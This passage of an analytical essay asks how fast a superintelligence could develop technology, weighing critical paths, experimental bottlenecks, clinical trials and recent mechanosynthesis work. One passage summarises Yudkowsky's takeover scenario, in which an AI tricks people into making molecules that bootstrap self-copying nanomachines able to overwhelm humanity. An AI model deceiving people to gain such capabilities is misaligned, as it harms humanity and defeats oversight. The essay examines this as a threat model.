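If a project requires twenty inventions that take two years each, one team would need forty years to make them all, and two teams would need at least twenty. If the longest chain of inventions that each depend on the one before has six steps, then enough teams to work on every available step at once could finish the project in twelve years. This chain is called the critical path. Adding more teams, even teams of geniuses, would not shorten the project further, because the six steps must still be done in order.

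Thinking can't remove the two years in this example. If human engineers also needed three years to work out each design, every step would take them five years and the whole chain thirty. An instant thinker would still need twelve years. That is a large improvement, but far short of the millionfold speed advantage that some writers expect.

The twelve years can change in several ways.

| Change to the project | Time until everything is ready |
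|---|---|
| None | 12 years |
| One step in the longest chain takes six months | 10.5 years |
| A new route makes three steps in the longest chain unnecessary | 10 years |
| Work on each step begins halfway through the one before | 7 years |
| Every step takes one year | 6 years |

Avoiding three steps saves only two years because the chain of five then becomes the longest. If the goal were just the last invention in the original chain, and that invention didn't depend on the chain of five, the wait would fall to six years. A good planner would therefore work out which inventions the goal needs before trying to speed any of them up.

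With the overlapping schedule, the builders begin each invention before they have finished testing the one it relies on, so they have to predict the test results. If a prediction is wrong, they may have to start the later invention again. A superintelligence would probably predict better than people do, and could also prepare for several possible results. How much it could shorten the tests themselves depends on what the tests involve.

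### Other routes, copying and leapfrogging

Unlike in the example, an invention often has no single fixed list of prerequisites, because several different technologies can do the same job. The wait ends when the first of them is ready, so a new route can shorten the wait but never lengthen it. People first flew in 1783, for example, in a balloon that needed no engine. In the 1780s, Watt needed to keep a piston rod moving in a straight line, but no machine could yet cut the long, flat metal guides for it to slide along. He designed a set of linked rods that did the job without guides, about thirty years before machines could cut them.

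How many ways there are to reach a goal depends on how precisely you specify it. Someone who only wants to leave the ground can use a balloon, but a passenger who wants to cross an ocean on schedule needs an engine. A superintelligence that wanted more computing power could consider many kinds of hardware, whereas one that wanted an exact copy of an existing chip would have far fewer options. Critics who show that one method is slow, such as a particular design for a tiny machine, haven't shown that every other way to reach the same goal is slow too.

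Latecomers can also skip stages that others had to go through. Many people in Africa got mobile phones without ever having a landline. This is called leapfrogging, and it works because someone else has already made the later technology. African phone companies could buy equipment that foreign manufacturers had spent decades developing. An AI would likewise start with everything people have made, but it couldn't skip stages by buying technology that doesn't exist yet.

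Copying nature can avoid some of this dependence, because people can copy things they don't know how to design. The essay *discontinuous paths* discusses brain emulation, a proposed way to get a working mind by copying a brain. It compares this to breaking into a store of nanotechnology that an advanced civilisation keeps locked up near ours. Small improvements in our lock-picking tools would give us nothing for years, and then a huge leap. Biologists have already made smaller leaps of this kind. The standard method for copying DNA in a laboratory needs an enzyme that survives near-boiling water, and they took one from a bacterium that lives in hot springs. Copying saved them the work of designing the enzyme, but most of the other prerequisites remained, including equipment to find the bacterium, purify the enzyme and heat the samples.

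Planning ahead has similar limits. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer, the analytical engine, in the 1830s but never completed it. Marginal Revolution gives it as a standard example of an idea ahead of its time. But tools may not have been the main obstacle. In 1991, London's Science Museum completed the calculating section of his second difference engine, a simpler machine, to a precision that Victorian workshops could have achieved, and it worked. Babbage lacked money and a reliable relationship with his engineer at least as much as he lacked accurate parts.

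### What present tools already allow

Some inventions could have come much earlier than they did. Potter lists the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete among the very late ones. The first stethoscope was a tube of rolled paper, and chemists had been making ether for about three hundred years before surgeons regularly used it to put patients to sleep. The hourglass seems to have been delayed even longer. Craftsmen were blowing glass 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass that Asterisk mentions is an Italian painting from 1338.

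Examples like these can mislead, because a missing prerequisite may be easy to overlook. Crawford warns on The Roots of Progress that anyone who says an invention could have come earlier has to check every part, material and manufacturing process. He had described an early bicycle as just wood and iron until a reader told him that it reportedly also used brass.

Physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in 2004 by peeling layers off graphite with sticky tape, which had existed since 1930. They also had to find the sheets, which are almost invisible. They could see them under an ordinary microscope because they had put them on silicon with an oxide coating of the right thickness, and such silicon became common only with the chip industry. The necessary tools had therefore probably been available for about forty years, long enough for a cleverer person to have isolated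 graphene sooner.

We can't tell from a list of late inventions how many are overdue now, because the list includes only the ones that somebody eventually made. It leaves out any cure or material that today's laboratories could produce but nobody has thought of. If there are many of these, a superintelligence could achieve a great deal in its first few years without any new instruments, though the steps after that might be much slower.

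### A tree that nobody can see

The idea of a tech tree comes from games, and it can mislead people. Asterisk traces it to the 1980 board game *Civilization* and to Sid Meier's 1991 video game, which made it popular. Meier reportedly put his tree together after cursory research and planned to replace it with a more accurate one, but kept it because players enjoyed it so much. Players can look up every technology and its requirements before they choose. They get most technologies by spending research points, so a player with twice as many points can advance about twice as fast. In the game, research is therefore the main requirement for new technology, which is close to the view that the tech tree argument is supposed to refute.

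Inventors don't know in advance which technologies are possible, what they will need, or how long they will take, so they spend years on routes that lead nowhere. The historical path to a technology is therefore usually longer than the shortest one, and a superintelligence with better judgement could avoid many of the dead ends. But it wouldn't know in advance everything a new technology requires either. It would sometimes discover a missing prerequisite only when a prototype failed, and then have to add a step to its plan.

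None of these objections refutes the claim that order matters. Even a superintelligence that could do anything physics allows couldn't use a tool before it existed, so it would still have to do some things before others. But it doesn't follow that the process must be long. A treatment for ageing could be ready in eighteen months if it were three steps away and each took six months, but it would take 150 years if it were thirty steps away and each took five years. The tech tree argument is compatible with either figure. Choosing between them would require a list of the missing prerequisites and an estimate of how long each would take to build and test.

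## Can faster thinking get round slow experiments?

Most steps towards a new technology take some thinking and some building and testing. A superintelligence could cut the thinking time to almost nothing. Physical tests would still need time, equipment and materials, and this experimental bottleneck would then limit its progress.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers ran into a similar problem in the 1960s. Adding processors speeds up only the parts of a program that can run side by side, and the other parts take as long as before. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that this limits what extra processors can achieve. In its general form, Amdahl's law covers any job in which a fraction *p* of the time goes on work that becomes *s* times faster:

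speed-up of the whole job = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a research project takes nine years of thought and one year of experiments, and thought becomes 10,000 times faster. The nine years shrink to about eight hours, but the experiments still take a year. The whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.1 + 0.9/10,000), or just under ten. Making thought a million times faster instead would save only about eight more hours. If experiments took up half of the original time, faster thinking would always less than double the pace.

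Yudkowsky and Soares accept this reasoning. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another online supplement to their book, they describe a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop stays the same, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster. They reply that a better mind would also find ways to spend less time in the shop. If experiments become *r* times shorter, the formula changes to

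speed-up = 1/((1 − *p*)/*r* + *p*/*s*).

| Change to the year of experiments | Time for the ten-year project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 10 times |
| Twice as short | 6 months | 20 times |
| Ten times shorter | 5 weeks | 99 times |
| A hundred times shorter | 4 days | 917 times |

The result now depends almost entirely on *r*, which nobody can work out from the AI's intelligence alone because it also depends on the experiments. The time they take is the number of tests that must be done in a row multiplied by the length of each test. A better thinker could reduce the number of tests without speeding up any of them. If four out of five experiments in a human project are false starts, a researcher who always chose well would finish the experiments in a fifth of the time.

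### Six ways to shorten the wait

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest six ways for a superintelligence to spend less time on experiments. Human researchers already use versions of all six, so there is some record of how well they work.

Faster thinking saves the most time when the answer is already in old data, because no new experiment is needed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives the gene-editing tool CRISPR as an example in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. CRISPR comes from a defence that bacteria use against viruses, and Amodei says that people had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. However, biologists in 1987 had seen only a set of odd repeats in bacterial DNA. In 2005, researchers searching databases recognised the pieces between the repeats as fragments of viruses, but only because other people had by then read the DNA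 of enough viruses. A better thinker could probably have saved years, though not all 25.

Simulation is another way to use old knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AIs can sometimes learn to control robots in simulation alone. In 2019, for example, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube using about 13,000 years of simulated practice and none on a real cube. The hand then solved real cubes, though only about one time in five when they were thoroughly scrambled. The programmers could write the simulator because physicists had known the laws of motion for centuries. To simulate a human cell equally well, programmers would need to know far more about how its parts behave, and much of that knowledge would have to come from experiments.

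A cleverer researcher might also find a quicker test that is just as reliable, but a quick test can give the wrong answer. People who survive a heart attack are more likely to die if their heartbeat is irregular, so doctors in the 1980s often gave them drugs that made it regular. Checking the heartbeat was a quick test of the drugs, because it changes within days, whereas a difference in deaths takes months or years to appear. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared deaths, 63 patients taking one of two such drugs had died, against 26 in a placebo group of about the same size. Somebody has to wait for the slow outcome at least once to find out whether a quick test predicts it, although researchers can sometimes avoid a new wait by using stored blood samples from people whose health has been tracked for decades.

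Many poor tests can replace one good test if their errors are independent. If 101 tests each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if all the tests of a drug use mouse cells, and the drug works differently in humans, they will probably all be wrong. More tests of the same kind would only make researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

Combining tests can save a lot of time. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium. A researcher could test half of them together, then half of the remaining group, and find the right one after ten successive tests. She could also run all ten tests at once. She numbers the compounds from 1 to 1,000 and writes each number in binary, using ten digits. The first test tube gets every compound whose first digit is 1, the second gets every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. The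 tubes in which the bacteria die show which digits of the right compound's number are 1. If a test takes a week, she has the answer in one week instead of ten. The method fails if the compounds interfere with one another, and each test still takes a week.

Better apparatus can shorten the test itself. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that asks a laboratory for a single bacterium able to make every drug it wants to try, or for one that takes instructions by radio, so that the AI needn't wait for human technicians. Developing either bacterium would require experiments of its own. Even fast-growing laboratory bacteria take about twenty minutes to divide, a long time for a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person.

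The last suggestion is to skip the test and build something that works whichever of the ten best guesses is right. This is sensible when few facts are in doubt. But suppose a machine depends on twenty unknown facts, and for each one the ten best guesses have a 95% chance of including the truth. If these chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that all ten guesses are wrong for at least one fact, and the machine won't have been built for that case even if it can handle every guess.

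Yudkowsky and Soares say engineers prepared for both outcomes in this way with GPS, whose satellites had one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. The real arrangement was slightly different. A test satellite launched in 1977 had a circuit that could correct its clock for relativity, by about 38 microseconds a day. Engineers left the circuit off for about twenty days, found that the clock's rate matched Einstein's prediction to within 1%, and then switched it on. Preparing for both outcomes meant they wouldn't need to launch another satellite if they were wrong, but they still did the test.

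### The genome and the eclipse

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as evidence that intelligent people find ways round bottlenecks. They say its planners expected to need fifteen years and $3 billion, and that it finished two years early and $300 million under budget, which is about right. They also say that most of the work happened in the last two years. That is close to the actual pace, but the date is wrong. According to the project's scientists, their coverage of the genome rose from about 10% to more than 90% in roughly fifteen months, ending in 2000. They spent most of the next three years filling gaps and correcting errors.

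The Human Genome Project finished in about twelve and a half years instead of the planned fifteen, a speed-up of only 1.2 times, but its planners had already allowed for better methods when they set the schedule. The price of sequencing is a better measure of how much the methods improved. Reading one human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, nearly 200,000 times less. This is strong evidence that people can make an experiment vastly cheaper and faster by improving the apparatus.

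However, reading DNA is unusually easy to speed up. Laboratories can cut a genome into millions of pieces and read them at the same time, without waiting for anything to age. Even so, the project's machines could not sequence about 8% of the genome, much of it highly repetitive. Researchers published those parts in 2022, after engineers had developed machines that could read much longer pieces.

Yudkowsky and Soares's other historical case is general relativity, which they say waited eight years for a test on new data. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915 and astronomers tested it at the eclipse of May 1919, so the wait was three and a half years. The eight-year count may start in 1911, when Einstein published an earlier prediction of how far the Sun bends starlight, which was half the correct figure. German astronomers travelled to Crimea to test that prediction in August 1914,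 but the First World War broke out and the Russians detained them. Einstein found the correct figure the following year by thinking.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the wait didn't hold up real progress, because Mercury's orbit had already shown careful thinkers that Einstein was right. Theorists did keep working. Karl Schwarzschild found an exact solution to the equations within weeks, and Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916. They could do this because a mistake would only have wasted their time, whereas a hospital that gives thousands of patients an untested drug risks harming them.

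Yudkowsky and Soares add that a faster civilisation could have tested the theory sooner by looking for the effects of black holes or, if it already had spaceflight, by comparing clocks on satellites, which would take less than a day. But the first accurate caesium clock dates from 1955 and the first satellite from 1957, so for someone in 1915, waiting for the next eclipse was probably quicker than inventing both. Better organisation would have helped more. American astronomers photographed an eclipse in June 1918 but got no clear result. They were using borrowed lenses because their own had been stuck in Russia since 1914.

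### Tests that find what nobody thought of

The journalist Timothy Lee thinks Yudkowsky and Soares underestimate how often even very clever people need to try things out. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of their book, he quotes their "best wild guess" that a superintelligence would need less than a week to crack the secrets of DNA and design new forms of life. He thinks this conflicts with their argument that engineers can't reliably control AI systems because they grow them instead of designing them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which produced peacocks' tails that no one could have predicted. Living things are also grown, so Lee argues that a superintelligence couldn't fully predict them and would have to do slow, error-prone experiments.

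The conflict is real but smaller than Lee suggests. Predicting where evolution will lead over a million years is much harder than predicting what one new gene will do to a bacterium. Unlike evolution, a designer can also choose the changes whose effects are easiest to predict. Lee's argument is stronger for an organism with hundreds of new parts that all affect one another, since one wrong prediction could make the others wrong too.

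In a discussion with readers on Understanding AI, Lee argued that a million AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed could design a new rocket quickly, but someone would still have to build and test it. One reader answered that physical tests are only a shortcut for people who can't simulate everything, and that nobody builds trial skyscrapers to see whether they fall down. Lee replied that every practical simulation leaves things out, and only a physical test can show whether the omissions matter. A supplier might also send a part that doesn't match its description, so the rocket on the launch pad would differ from the one in the simulation.

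Engineers can do a lot with accumulated knowledge. Skyscraper designers, for example, mostly use materials and structures whose behaviour they know well, and they often test small models of unusual shapes in a wind tunnel. Engineers have been less successful when they went further from what they knew. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which was much more slender than earlier suspension bridges, opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November, after a moderate wind made it twist in a way its designers had not considered.

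Yudkowsky and Soares offer a good example in space probes. Programmers write software that doesn't quite work and then fix it, because they can easily try again. The builders of a probe get only one attempt, so they think much harder beforehand. The James Webb Space Telescope unfolded correctly on its first try in space, though it had over 300 parts or steps that could each have ruined the mission by failing. But its builders had spent years testing it on the ground. In 2018, screws and washers came loose after a test exposed it to the noise levels of a launch. More thinking can reduce the number of tests in space to one, but the telescope's builders managed this partly by doing more tests on Earth.

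### How quickly each field can check an answer

The share of a project that consists of thinking varies widely between fields. In *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey*, Hutchison (2026) ranks the sciences by how much they depend on the physical world, from mathematics and computer science, which depend on it least, through physics and chemistry to biology. He argues that AI advances first where people can check hypotheses quickly and cheaply.

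| Question | How someone checks the answer | Typical time for one check |
|---|---|---|
| Is this proof valid? | A program checks every step | Less than a day |
| Does this attack break the code? | Run it against a random secret key | Hours |
| Which of 30 catalysts works best? | An automated laboratory tests them together | 2 hours |
| Does this vaccine prevent an infection? | Compare volunteers with and without it | Months |
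| Does this drug make mice live longer? | Wait for the mice to die | About 3 years |

AI has moved fastest in mathematics. djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AIs, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Checking the results hardly slowed this down. Fortune (2026) reports that when an AI settled a problem open since 1939, other people had verified the result by the next morning. The computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long, and Hutchison reports that the maintainers of the checking program certified it within a day.

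Quick checks also reduce the time and money lost to failure. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October released full or partial solutions to 372 of them. Each solution took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI soon had to withdraw three and repair fourteen. The success rate was about 9%, which is close to the rate for new drugs that enter human trials, but a drug company may need several years to find out that a drug has failed.

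A result can be proved before anyone can use it. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of the 372 results, though he had no doubt that some of the ideas would prove useful once mathematicians understood them. Nobody can yet explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a form people can read. If people insist on understanding each result before they build on it, the time they spend reading becomes part of the slow fraction in Amdahl's law.

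Cryptography already shows this effect. In Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), a model and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. They needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, although HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Breaking its smallest version now takes about 2³⁸ steps, 67 million times fewer than the expected 2⁶⁴. The attack was easy to check because the researchers could run it from start to finish.

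The same model improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. No one could run this attack, because it requires the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. The model found the method in a week, and two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then spent nearly a month confirming it. Finding the method instantly would have cut the total from about five weeks to four. An AI that could prove its method correct in a form that a program could check might have saved much more time.

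Chemists are trying to speed up their own checks by automating them. In a self-driving laboratory, as described in the 2026 survey *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, software summarises what is known so far and chooses the next experiment, robots carry it out, and the results feed into the next choice. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes one such system, which tested 30 catalysts side by side in two hours, and a facility at Carnegie Mellon University with more than 80 major instruments. Hutchison reports that in June OpenAI connected a model to an automated laboratory that ran 10,080 reactions to improve one difficult step in chemical synthesis.

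A laboratory that never stopped could complete over 4,000 two-hour cycles a year, each building on the results of the last. That is probably enough for a superintelligence to make very rapid progress on any question it can answer with a two-hour test. A catalyst that has to last for years in a factory must also be tested for durability. Engineers can often speed up that test with extra heat or current, as long as the catalyst wears out the way it would in normal use.

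Automated laboratories can also produce wrong answers faster. In 2023, researchers reported that one called A-Lab had made dozens of new materials with little human help. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that after a published correction, nobody should treat this as a settled discovery of 43 new materials. A better mind might have interpreted the measurements correctly, but it would still have needed measurements good enough to tell similar materials apart. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that a wrong command to a laboratory robot can also break equipment or put people in danger.

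### Skills that need practice

Progress in fields where results can be checked might not spread to other fields. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) responds to forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research inside a data centre and soon become superhuman at everything. He argues that AIs get good at whatever they can practise. For most jobs, he writes, the available text describes the work without recording how anyone did it. Programming is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work. A model's training data may include a lot of advice about negotiating but very few complete negotiations.

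The usual answer is that a better AI would learn more from each example, but Reed replies that this doesn't help if there are no relevant examples. He doubts that simulation could supply them, because an AI can't simulate customers whose preferences nobody knows yet and can't tell whether its simulation is right. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. For example, he says human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. An AI that improved itself against tests like this could get excellent scores and still perform worse than expected in real use.

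The mathematics of 2026 fits Reed's view quite well, since an AI can practise proofs all day with a program that checks them. His argument is weaker on continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills while working. He doubts that researchers could develop a good method for this without realistic problems to test it on. Yet human brains evolved long before there were aeroplanes, and people can learn to fly one in a few months. A data centre full of games, programs and scientific puzzles might be varied enough to produce a similarly general ability to learn.

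Such an AI would still need practice when it began a new job, but it could get a lot of practice at once. If 100,000 copies each worked for a day and shared what they learned, they would have more than 270 years of experience by the evening. That could be excellent training for jobs like handling customer complaints, where results arrive within minutes, but it would be poor training for running a company, because after one day none of the copies would know which of its decisions would turn out well for the company ten years later. Reed still expects superintelligence to arrive, but more slowly, as companies put AI to work across the economy and collect the data.

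### How fast could medicine go?

Amodei has made the best-known estimate for a field where experiments are slow. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines millions of AIs that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners and work ten to a hundred times faster than people. He predicts that they would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. He reasons in terms of what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much extra intelligence helps when other things stay the same. An air force with plenty of pilots and no spare planes gains little from another pilot, and research may gain little from more intelligence if something else is scarce. He lists five things that could be:

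- the speed of the outside world, including how fast cells and animals grow
- data
- predictability, because some systems are too complex or chaotic to forecast
- permission and cooperation from people, including the rules for clinical trials
- room within the laws of physics

Amodei expects these limits to hold an AI back most at the beginning. Over time, it could find ways round some of them, for example by using cells in a dish to learn things that used to require experiments on live animals.

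By Amdahl's law, faster thinking alone can't produce Amodei's tenfold speed-up unless thinking takes up at least 90% of the time in biology today, which is hard to believe. If experiments take up half the time, the AIs would also have to cut that time to a fifth. Amodei thinks they could do this mainly by choosing better projects. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which he takes as a sign that skill matters more than long searches. But the reason could also be that successful scientists get more money and better students. His observation that many discoveries began as small, neglected projects has a similar weakness, because nobody keeps a list of the ones that led nowhere.

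He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical about 100 years in one, even though both would need a similar average pace. The difference is that some delays don't depend on how many people are working. If a cure needs four year-long rounds of animal tests, one after another, no team can finish it in one year, but enough teams working in parallel could finish thousands of such cures in ten. The 1,000-year figure is still doubtful, because a real millennium of progress would include discoveries that need far more than four successive steps.

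The COVID-19 vaccines show how little time the thinking part of a medical project can take. In January 2020, scientists at Moderna and the US government settled the design of their vaccine two days after Chinese researchers published the virus's genetic sequence. US regulators authorised it eleven months later. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved two days, although the design relied on years of earlier research that a superintelligence might have shortened. For most of those eleven months, the developers were testing the vaccine and preparing to manufacture it. The main trial gave 30,000 volunteers two injections of vaccine or placebo, four weeks apart, and then waited for enough of them to fall ill. The analysis covered 196 cases, 185 of them in the placebo group.

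With twice as many volunteers, the organisers would have seen that many cases in roughly half the time. Each volunteer would still have needed six weeks to receive both injections and develop immunity. Amodei thinks regulators could have approved such vaccines in about two months. He also argues that trials usually take so long because most drugs work so weakly that researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit.

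Drugs against ageing are a harder case because their effects build up slowly. Suppose a drug slows ageing by 20% and researchers test it on 70-year-olds. About 2% of people that age die each year, and the death rate doubles with every eight years of age. After one year, the people taking the drug are biologically only about ten weeks younger than those not taking it, so their death rate is less than 2% lower. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the benefit from deaths alone, a one-year trial would need about 20 million volunteers. A five-year trial would need roughly 140,000, and a ten-year trial roughly 15,000.

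Larger trials can therefore replace some of the waiting, but the cost rises very steeply. A reliable biological measure of ageing would help much more, and Amodei thinks it may be the most important thing ageing research lacks. Researchers using such a measure would have to avoid the mistake doctors made with irregular heartbeats.

A much better drug would also be easier to test. If a drug quickly lowered the death rate of 70-year-olds to that of 62-year-olds, a trial with about 4,000 volunteers could show the benefit within a year. Nobody would yet know whether the drug caused harm after twenty years, and patients would have to decide whether to wait for that evidence before taking it.

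## Could a superintelligence build nanotechnology quickly?

Molecular nanotechnology is a good test of the arguments so far, because most people on both sides agree that physics allows some form of it. They disagree about whether a superintelligence starting with today's laboratories could build it within a few years.

The engineer Eric Drexler worked out the idea in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Chemists usually make a substance by mixing ingredients, which collide at random until enough of them react. Drexler proposed tiny mechanical arms that would press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot, a process called mechanosynthesis. One of his designs is a set of gears with about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. A factory with many such arms and gears could make many kinds of object, including the parts of another factory. In *Nanotechnology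 and Protein Synthesis*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares report that such factories could double in number every hour, even on Drexler's cautious assumptions.

Cells already contain molecular machines that can build copies of themselves, but they work differently.

| | Machinery in cells | Drexler's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Main material | Proteins, which weak forces fold into shape | Stiff solids such as diamond, with strong bonds throughout |
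| How parts meet | Mostly by drifting through water until they collide | Mechanical arms carry them into position |
| Products | Proteins, and materials that proteins help to make, such as bone and wood | In principle, a wide range of solid objects |
| Status | Billions of years old | Designs on paper, and a few first steps in the laboratory |

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution used weakly folded proteins because a small change to one often produces another that works. They say an engineer doesn't need that property and could choose stronger materials. Their main example is an artificial red blood cell that the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas designed in 1998. It would store oxygen under high pressure in a diamond or sapphire-like shell and deliver 236 times as much as a natural cell of the same volume, so people could hold their breath for about four hours. Yudkowsky and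 Soares admit that building one is "another matter entirely".

Yudkowsky has long used rapid nanotechnology to illustrate what a superintelligence could do. In his scenario, an AI with only an internet connection designs molecules and gets people to make them without knowing their purpose. The molecules form a crude machine, which helps build better ones, until the AI has tiny self-copying devices that could overwhelm humanity before anyone reacted.

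The example suits his argument because the AI starts with so little. If the plan could work, keeping a hostile superintelligence away from weapons and robots wouldn't make it safe. The AI would also need only one machine to begin with. If the number of machines doubled every hour, and they had enough energy and materials, there would be over 16 million after a day. Like Bostrom, Yudkowsky treats such a scenario as only a lower bound, and he and Soares say their case for the danger doesn't depend on it.

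### What laboratories had achieved by 2023

titotal, the physicist who calculated the attraction between two falling apples, investigated how close anyone had come to building such machines. The most serious attempt he found was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle helped to start in the early 2000s. They planned to place atoms on diamond, assemble complicated structures, run many tools at once and have self-copying factories on the market by 2030.

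Almost all of their published work was theoretical. In one design, a tool places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool can hold an atom only by bonding to it, so titotal compares the process to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to a wall and then tearing your hand away. Leaving the carbon on the diamond would take more energy than picking it up again, and in one set of simulations the best version of the tool failed four times out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, it succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

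Only one experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty in Nottingham, joined the project. After ten months of work on diamond, they had a few blurred images of its surface. Whenever the microscope's tip lost its shape, they had to move it to a piece of metal to repair it, then bring it back. They switched to silicon, where repairs are easier, and built a switch that they could flip by pushing it with the tip.

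titotal concluded in 2023 that the field was nearly dead and had never placed even a few carbon atoms on diamond. He guessed that self-copying factories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Earlier forecasts had been far too optimistic. In 1999, for example, Yudkowsky had guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

### Building with carbon in 2026

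The research had continued inside a company. According to a scientist's biography in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, he joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017. Nanofactory is now called CBN Nano Technologies. *Mechanosynthesis*, an overview of the company's experiments, notes that Freitas and Merkle co-authored its three main papers.

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a flat surface and measures a tiny electric current between them, but researchers have little control over how the atoms at the tip are arranged. The company's researchers solved this old problem by swapping the positions of the tip and the flat surface. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) describe a microscope that moves a flat silicon chip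 over identical molecules standing on a surface. Each molecule acts as a sharp tip with a known structure.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used these molecules as tools for building. Each one holds up a pair of carbon atoms, with a germanium atom below and an iodine atom as a cap. The researchers work in a near-perfect vacuum, four degrees above absolute zero, and place each pair in four steps:

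1. They remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip's coating, which leaves two reactive spots.
2. They use a voltage to knock the iodine cap off a molecule.
3. They lower the chip a little at a time until the carbon bonds to the silicon.
4. They pull the chip back, which breaks the bond between germanium and carbon and leaves the carbon on the chip.

Cowie and colleagues placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X. They also added pairs to others already on the chip, making four-atom chains that lay across a groove in its surface. Between 84% and 97% of attempts succeeded, depending on the structure.

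This is an advance on what titotal found, although the surface was silicon, not diamond. In 2023 Moriarty had told him that researchers were mostly moving atoms across surfaces, and that routinely picking up an atom and dropping it was much harder. Getting past that point took the company 18 years. A superintelligence might have thought of the upside-down microscope on its first day, but somebody would still have had to make the molecules and the chips.

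The success rate is impressive for placing single atoms but far too low for building a machine. Placing 3,500 atoms, the number in Drexler's gears, two at a time would take 1,750 steps. If each step worked 93% of the time, the chance of finishing without a mistake would be about 1 in 10⁵⁵. Unless the builder could find and correct mistakes, an even chance of success would require a failure rate of no more than about one step in 2,500.

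Speed is a problem too. A typical bacterium contains very roughly 10¹¹ atoms. One tool that placed a pair every second would need about 1,600 years to place that many, and the present method is much slower because researchers take a new image after every small movement. Drexler's plan therefore depends on huge numbers of tools, which is why he wanted machines that could build more machines.

### Two bonds of almost equal strength

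Even a single step can be hard to predict. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same kind of tool on silicon without a hydrogen coating. When the chip pulls back, the carbon pair may stay on the chip or return with the tool, and it sometimes pulls a silicon atom out of the chip. They calculated that the bond at the tool's end takes 5.213 electronvolts (a unit of energy convenient for single atoms) to break and the one at the chip's end takes 5.184, a difference of about half of one per cent. The tool left its carbon on the chip in 107 of 197 attempts.

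Cowie and colleagues also calculated nearly equal energies for the two bonds, 5.200 and 5.139 eV. By these figures, the bond at the chip's end should break first and the carbon should go back with the tool, but in the experiments it nearly always stayed on the chip. A more detailed simulation of the whole movement gave the right result, but they published it with the experiment, so it didn't test whether they could have predicted the outcome.

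Small errors in energy matter because their effect on a reaction is exponential. If two reactions driven by heat compete, and one has an energy barrier lower by Δ*E*, it will happen more often by a factor of about

e^(Δ*E*/*kT*).

At room temperature *kT* is about 0.026 eV, so an error of 0.1 eV changes the predicted ratio about fiftyfold. A designer could expect a reaction to go the right way 98% of the time and find that it does so only half the time.

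### The cost of simulating matter

Physicists have known the equation that determines these energies since 1926, when Erwin Schrödinger published it. titotal explains why a computer can't simply solve it. Electrons repel one another, so the equation has to describe all of their positions together. Suppose a computer divides space into ten points in each direction, or 1,000 points in all. Describing one electron takes 1,000 numbers, and describing two takes a million, one for each pair of positions. For *N* electrons, the computer needs

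1,000^*N* = 10^(3*N*) numbers.

The basic unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. That makes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many of the numbers repeat because electrons are interchangeable, but over 10⁵⁴ different ones remain, more than 10,000 times the number of atoms in the Earth. No mind could store such a list, so even a superintelligence would have to use a shortcut.

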